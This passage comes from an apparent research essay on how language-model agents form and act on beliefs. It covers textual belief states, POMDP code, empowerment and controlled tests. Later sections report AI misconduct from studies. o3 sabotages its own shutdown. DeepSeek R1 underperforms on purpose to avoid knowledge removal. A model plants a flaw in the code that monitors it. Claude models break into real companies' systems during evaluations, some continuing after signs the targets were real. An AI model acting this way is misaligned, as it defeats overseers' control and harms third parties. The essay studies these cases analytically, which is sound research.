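The summarising version did much worse, mostly because its belief model was untrained. Skipping that training lowered the average by about 22 points with either base model. Restricting the untrained model to summaries lowered the average by about 12 more.

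On Cooking, the larger model did better with no written belief. Singh and colleagues also removed the two rewards for accurate beliefs, which another language model assigns by comparing the agent's claims with the game. Without them, success on Quest fell from 88% to 72%, but success on Cooking rose from 69% to 82%. Rewarding accurate beliefs can therefore make an agent worse at a task, perhaps because the rewards cover many facts the task does not depend on.

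They also measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. Singh and colleagues describe it as staying below 0.25 throughout, but both figures are above that level, so the agent's labels did worse on this measure than a constant answer of 50%.

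Part of the poor score comes from counting the label "unknown" as a probability of 0, although the agent's instructions define it as having no evidence. In early steps, 68% of the claims with this label were true. Counting them as 0 gives those claims an average score of 0.68, while counting them as 0.5 would give 0.25. At the top of the scale, at least 95% of "confirmed" claims were true.

Two features of the training make these figures harder to trust. The language model that judged whether claims were true was from the same version of Qwen as the one that assigned the accuracy rewards, so the agent had been trained to satisfy a very similar judge. Training also rewarded the belief model for spreading its claims evenly over the seven labels, which discouraged it from calling everything "confirmed" but also rewarded it for expressing doubt about things it had plainly seen.

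The agent's score does not show whether it looked for missing information. The larger model averaged 45 steps in Cooking, compared with 32 for the agent without a written belief. The extra steps could come from careful checking or from getting lost.

### Text as the only link to the past

A model can write an inaccurate belief and still make good predictions if it can also read the history. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Textual Belief States for World Models* that a model with access to both its written belief and the history could even write the same meaningless text every time and predict perfectly from the history alone.

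The solution is to remove the history after the model has read it once and written a list of facts. From then on, the model must predict the next list from the current list and the agent's action, then predict the next observation from the new list and the same action. Training generates several lists for each history, several next lists for each of those, and several observations for each next list. It rewards observations that contain the right facts and gives each list the average reward of what was generated from it.

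Gao and colleagues compared this strict model with a "leaky" one that could still read the history. They used a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented facts, and applied it to the predicted observations and to the written lists. For the lists, they compared against the true facts needed to produce the next observation. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Observation score, leaky | Observation score, strict | List score, leaky | List score, strict |
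|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, complex observations | 0.633 | 0.614 | 0.271 | 0.329 |
| ScienceWorld, complex observations | 0.356 | 0.728 | 0.365 | 0.574 |
| TextWorld, nine steps ahead | 0.433 | 0.570 | 0.106 | 0.210 |

The TextWorld comparison supports the paper's main point. The two models predicted the next observation about equally well, but the leaky model's lists were less accurate. At nine steps ahead, the strict model's lists scored about twice as high as the leaky model's, though their score of 0.210 was still low.

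The paper's other main proof is that if the strict model's predictions are perfect, its written text must contain everything in the history that helps predict the next observation. This holds if a given history always produces the same text, but it can fail if the model samples its text. After one favourable check of the directory, such a model could write "scratch" 85% of the time and "live" 15% of the time. Averaged over many samples, it would give another favourable result a probability of 0.745, which is correct, even though none of its texts would record any uncertainty.

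In the tests, the model always chose the most likely next token instead of sampling, so it produced a single list of facts for each history, without probabilities. An agent that planned from such a list could delete the directory after one favourable check.

These experiments used recorded games, so the model never chose an action. They tested how well the model kept and updated information in a text, but did not test whether an agent would look for missing facts or use the ones it had.

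### Leaving the update to a program

A conventional program can perform the Bayes update exactly or nearly exactly if someone supplies the POMDP. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write that POMDP as code. Its system, Pinductor, gives the model a description of the task, ten recorded runs and a list of the state variables. The runs contain actions, observations and rewards, but not the hidden states.

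The language model writes programs for the starting distribution, the transitions, the observations and the rewards. To test them, Pinductor creates a set of guessed states, called particles, and moves each one according to the transition program. It gives more weight to particles whose predicted observations are close to the real one. The language model then receives a score and examples of failed predictions, and revises its code. Once the code is good enough, a planning program chooses actions using the weighted particles as its belief.

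Six and colleagues tested this method on small grid worlds, a block-stacking task and the game Minesweeper. They report that it matched an earlier system that learns the true hidden states after each run, and was competitive with standard reinforcement learning methods that had 330 times as many practice runs. During planning, its beliefs became increasingly concentrated on the true state. Results were better with more capable language models and worse when the researchers withheld information about what things in the environment meant, so the method relies heavily on the language model's prior knowledge.

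In this design, the language model does not update the belief, so it cannot ignore an observation during a run. If the belief is wrong, the likely causes are a mistake in the code or too few particles. Because the planner works with beliefs, it can choose an action to gain information, as an optimal agent does when it checks the directory.

A belief concentrated on the true state may not be calibrated, because its certainty depends partly on a constant the researchers chose. The observation programs usually predict a single exact observation, so Six and colleagues use a formula that also gives similar observations some probability. The constant sets how quickly that probability falls with distance from the predicted observation. Halving the constant makes each observation count roughly as if it had arrived twice, which in the directory problem would turn a belief of 0.85 into 0.97.

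The method also needs a list of state variables. In a grid world, these include the contents of each square and the agent's position, but no such list exists for a company's server.

### Whether the written belief drives the action

The planner in Pinductor acts on its belief by construction, but a language model that writes a belief and then an action might not. In the method of Wang and colleagues, the same model writes both in one passage, with the latest observation still in its prompt. It could choose the action from that observation, with little influence from the belief it wrote. Agent-BRACE makes it harder to ignore the belief, because the model that acts cannot see the earlier history and has to rely on the written claims for anything the agent learned more than one step ago.

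A direct test would change the agent's written belief and leave everything else the same. If the text says the key is in the drawer, a researcher could replace "drawer" with "cupboard" and see where the agent goes. Wang and colleagues took a step in this direction by adding the true state to the history. Their experiment shows that text about the state can affect what an agent does, but the added text came from the researchers rather than from the agent's own account of its belief.

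Researchers can also look for beliefs in a network's internal activity. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences generated by simple hidden processes. Although the networks were trained only to predict the next symbol, a linear transformation of their internal activity reproduced the geometric pattern formed by the correct belief states.

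That comparison was possible because Shai and colleagues knew the hidden process and could calculate the correct belief after every sequence. The networks also took no actions. For a large language model working on a server, nobody can calculate the correct belief to compare with its internal activity. Singh and colleagues cite *Emergent World Beliefs*, a 2025 study by Kamel and colleagues of internal representations in stochastic games, but object that beliefs of this kind are hard for outsiders to interpret or verify. Even a perfect match would not show whether the network uses the belief when it acts, so researchers would again have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

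### Testing whether agents look

An agent's failure to seek information matters especially for option preservation, because free observations can raise its expected POWER. Success rates, yes–no questions and prediction scores do not isolate this failure. An agent may search a room to find out what is there, because it has forgotten that it already looked, or because it tends to open every door.

A test needs a check with a known accuracy and a known penalty, so that a researcher can calculate when the check is worth making. The directory problem has both. After one favourable result, the researcher could offer the agent a choice between a bet on the next check's result and lotteries with known odds. An agent that has updated correctly would choose the bet over a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, but not over one with an 80% chance.

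The researcher would then run the problem twice from that point, once with another check available and once without. The best action is to check again if possible and otherwise stop. An agent that bets correctly has failed to seek information if it stops both times, and has failed to act on what it believes if it deletes the directory both times.

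## Records of agents in testing and use

A researcher who controls the directory problem can offer the agent bets or remove a check, but most records of real agents contain only what the agent did and wrote. If an agent in such a record blocks its own shutdown or enters a system outside its task, it may be keeping its options open, or it may be wrong about where it is or what its user wants.

### One action, several explanations

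Suppose an agent in the directory problem has seen one favourable result and must now delete or stop. Deleting a scratch copy is worth 1 to it, and deleting live data is worth $-L$. If it believes the directory is scratch with probability $b$, it deletes when

$$\frac{b}{1-b}>L$$

The left side is the odds that the directory is scratch, which should be 5.67 to 1 after one favourable result. An agent that deletes with $L=10$ must be overestimating those odds. But an agent with the correct belief would also delete if it gave less weight to live data and had $L=5$.

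Watching the agent for longer may not help. Suppose one agent starts with even odds and $L=5$, while another starts with odds of 2 to 1 and $L=10$. Each check result multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor, so the second agent's odds are always twice the first's. As long as they can only delete or stop, they make the same choice after every series of results. An observer therefore can't work out an agent's belief or its goal without assuming something about the other.

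Gerson and Aditya describe a practical version of this problem in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. A developer who catches a model adding a security flaw to the code that monitors it may not know whether the model was confused, thought it was following instructions, or was undermining oversight. Each explanation calls for a different response.

### Measuring influence without a goal

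One can also leave goals out and measure how much an agent influences its surroundings. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use a quantity called empowerment, which is how much an agent's action reveals about a later state to someone who already knows the current one:

$$\mathcal E(\pi)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{\Pr(s_*\mid s_t,a_t)}{\Pr(s_*\mid s_t)}\right]$$

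The average covers the states $s_t$ that the agent visits, the actions $a_t$ it takes there, and later states $s_*$ at randomly chosen times, with sooner times more likely. This version uses the agent's actual behaviour, whereas older definitions use the most influential way of choosing actions.

POWER, by contrast, measures how well an optimal agent could do from a state, averaged over many goals. In the three-outcome case, the junction's POWER is the same for an agent that goes to x and y equally often as for one that always goes to x. The first agent has one bit of empowerment over where it ends up, even if it chooses at random. The second has none, because once the state is known, its action gives no further information about where it ends up.

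The two quantities differ more when the state is hidden. If a hidden coin decides which exit leads to x, the agent's choice of exit determines the outcome, so its empowerment given the true state is one bit. But without a sign, the agent cannot steer towards the outcome it wants. The same formula gives zero when it uses only what the agent sees, because the choice of exit then gives no information about the outcome. Song and colleagues define empowerment on hidden states but estimate it from text. Their method allows one state to have several descriptions, but does not account for different states that share a description.

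The estimate starts with a language model, which turns each observation and action into a list of numbers. One network then encodes the present observation, either alone or together with the action, and a second network encodes a later observation. Comparing the two encodings gives a score for how well the later observation fits. Training raises the scores of observations that actually followed and lowers those of observations from other runs. The estimate is the average amount by which including the action raises the score.

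Song and colleagues compared their estimates of empowerment with directly calculated values in a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and found rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, empowerment rose with average reward in three of the four domains (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94), but not in the fourth, online shopping. When the WebArena results were pooled, the correlation was only 0.39.

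In the retail part of *τ-bench*, weaker models had higher empowerment than stronger ones. The weaker models invented many kinds of invalid tool call, and each kind produced a different error message. As with the frozen screen in the pixel example, varied actions produced varied text without giving the agent any control.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure picks up a gain in access. They changed a WebArena site so that the agent had to log in before doing its administrative tasks. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. The measure could therefore help a monitor notice new access without a list of what to look for. The result does not show that the agent was seeking power,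 because the task required the login.

A Qwen model had high empowerment on WebArena's Reddit tasks despite doing badly at them. In 40% of its runs, it left the test site for real websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking", but the model may have mistaken the real site for the test one. Its empowerment would be the same whether or not it made that mistake.

### Shutdown tests and the user's intent

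In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, and sometimes did so even after an instruction to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models did not know which of two instructions mattered more. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition:

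| Condition | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. Submitting answers early or looking at a file counted as non-compliance, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that the model resisted in the other 93% of runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also did not try to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

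The hidden variable here is what the user wants. A model that cares only about the user's wishes will keep working if it thinks the user probably wants the problems finished. A clear statement of priority removes that reason to continue but not a survival drive, which the threat of replacement should strengthen. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate under those instructions is probably below 0.3%. This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in that setting, though a model with a weak one could still follow a clear instruction.

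The model's written reasoning also supports this. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning and in 89% of those with one. The off-switch game leaves out this uncertainty by assuming that the robot knows the human's decision is genuine.

Palisade had also tried clearer wording in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, where its strongest prompt told the model that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer prompts reduced resistance but did not end it. Google DeepMind ran Palisade's prompts in its own test and confirmed that they worked less well than Google DeepMind's. The full compliance in the table therefore depends on the exact wording. The successful prompt also told the model to keep requesting problems, because in some runs the model had stopped issuing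 commands, believing that this was how to comply. The increase from 84% to 100% may therefore be partly due to clearer directions about what to do, in addition to clearer priorities.

A Palisade researcher later wrote that the team never claimed to have found a survival drive, and agreed that the resistance came largely from a drive to finish the task. The remaining dispute is over what that implies. A critic commenting on the reply argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is the behaviour safety researchers worry about, and that an explicit instruction outweighs this reasoning but does not remove it. One of the investigators answered that a model may avoid shutdown because shutdown would ruin its current task, without any general tendency to preserve itself.

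As the critic says, the power theorems do not need a survival drive, since they concern agents that keep options open for the sake of other goals. But the table does not show that Gemini had such a goal independently of its user. A model that was trying to satisfy the user but was unsure whether the user wanted the answers or the shutdown would have behaved in much the same way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that most of Palisade's results for the other twelve models it discusses could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the finding that some systems resist in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems would resist when the result was catastrophic.

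Clarifying the user's intent similarly reduced deliberate underperformance. Gerson and Aditya gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test along with a document stating that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have knowledge removed. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its reasoning often quoted a line about wanting to determine whether it could be deployed, and interpreted this as meaning that the user wanted a low score. Two sets of changes meant to prevent that interpretation reduced the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to R1's ordinary error rate.

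Those changes clarified intent, but they also buried the consequences in a longer document and marked them as a note for developers or as text removed from the models' view, so R1 may have given them less attention. *Why Did My Model Do That?* calls careful changes to the prompt or environment by far the most effective way to check an explanation, but warns that it can be hard to tell what a change altered.

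### Evaluations connected to the real internet

Nothing real was at stake in the shutdown tests, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing security exercises against fictional targets. Anthropic had told them that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

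According to the July account, all three models at first took the real systems for parts of the exercise, and then responded differently to signs that they were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. In some runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, decided that it was in a simulation, and never revisited the question.
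- An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had acted on a false belief. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a response on the forum LessWrong, called for better thinking about what a model believes when it engages in motivated reasoning.

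In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier interpretation, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It also reported a fourth incident, from January. Its researchers had edited the model's input at particular points in the records of the first three incidents and let the model continue from there.

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was acting on real systems. Separate copies of the model, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged that 79% came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions. This resembles belief inertia, but the bias here favoured finishing the task.

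Correcting Mythos 5's belief about whether the system was real did not reliably change its actions. When it was about to commit to its harmful plan, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of continuations that mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share that acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then 22% of continuations looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

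In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. At 5%, an agent weighing expected values would go ahead only if it gave harm to a real third party less than 19 times the weight of success in the exercise. At 1%, the limit rises to 99 times. The lower estimate made the same action look compatible with much more concern for other people, which is a reason not to infer a model's goal from its stated belief.

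For Opus 4.7, the important hidden variable was whether it had permission to access the system. The model said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system, but it almost never checked whether it had permission. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (67%, compared with 69% without the evidence). A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining action was reading rather than changing anything. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

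The research model's decision to stop, which had seemed the most encouraging result in July, turned out to be unusual. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. That rate fell to zero if the company looked fictional and rose to 100% if the model's reasoning began with a statement that the company was real. In another test, Anthropic gave the model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, and it always gave up within four turns of finding that its original target was gone. Both the model's belief about whether the company was real and the lack of an acceptable way to stop affected whether it kept going.

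These experiments are much better evidence than the original records because they show what happens when one part of the situation changes. However, each continuation began from a record that already contained the model's earlier conduct, and other language models graded most of the results. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the transcripts.

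### Varying the belief and the goal separately

A controlled test would first keep the agent's goal fixed and change what it is told about the hidden state, then keep that information fixed and change the goal. Suppose an agent deletes the directory after one favourable result. Here is what four explanations predict if a researcher tells it that the directory is live or, in a separate run, that losing live data now counts as −100 instead of −10:

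| Why the agent deletes | Told that the directory is live | Told of the larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| It is 92% sure of scratch instead of 85% | Stops | Stops |
| It counts any loss at half its stated size | Stops | Stops |
| It thinks the user does not mind losing live data | Deletes | Stops |
| It does not care what the user loses | Deletes | Deletes |

Opus 4.7 resembled the agent in the third row, because its behavior changed little when it learned that the company was real but a lot when it learned that it had no permission. Mythos 5 fits the first two rows better, because it mostly stopped once it had an unambiguous statement. Those two rows are identical, so this test cannot show whether Mythos 5 was too sure that it was in a simulation or not concerned enough about being wrong.

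A bet that pays a prize if the next check gives a favourable result could distinguish an agent that is 92% sure it has found a scratch directory from one that is 85% sure. The surer agent should expect a favourable result with 79% probability, and the other with 74.5%. If the alternative is a lottery with a 77% chance of the same prize, the surer agent should take the bet and the other should take the lottery. This assumes that each agent wants the prize just as much whichever kind of directory it has found.

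Such a test also needs a hidden state that researchers can safely misrepresent. When Anthropic rebuilt its exercises as simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Simulations therefore cannot reproduce cases where an agent mistakes the real world for a simulation. Researchers could instead mislead an agent about whether a disposable directory has a backup, and see whether it deletes the only copy.
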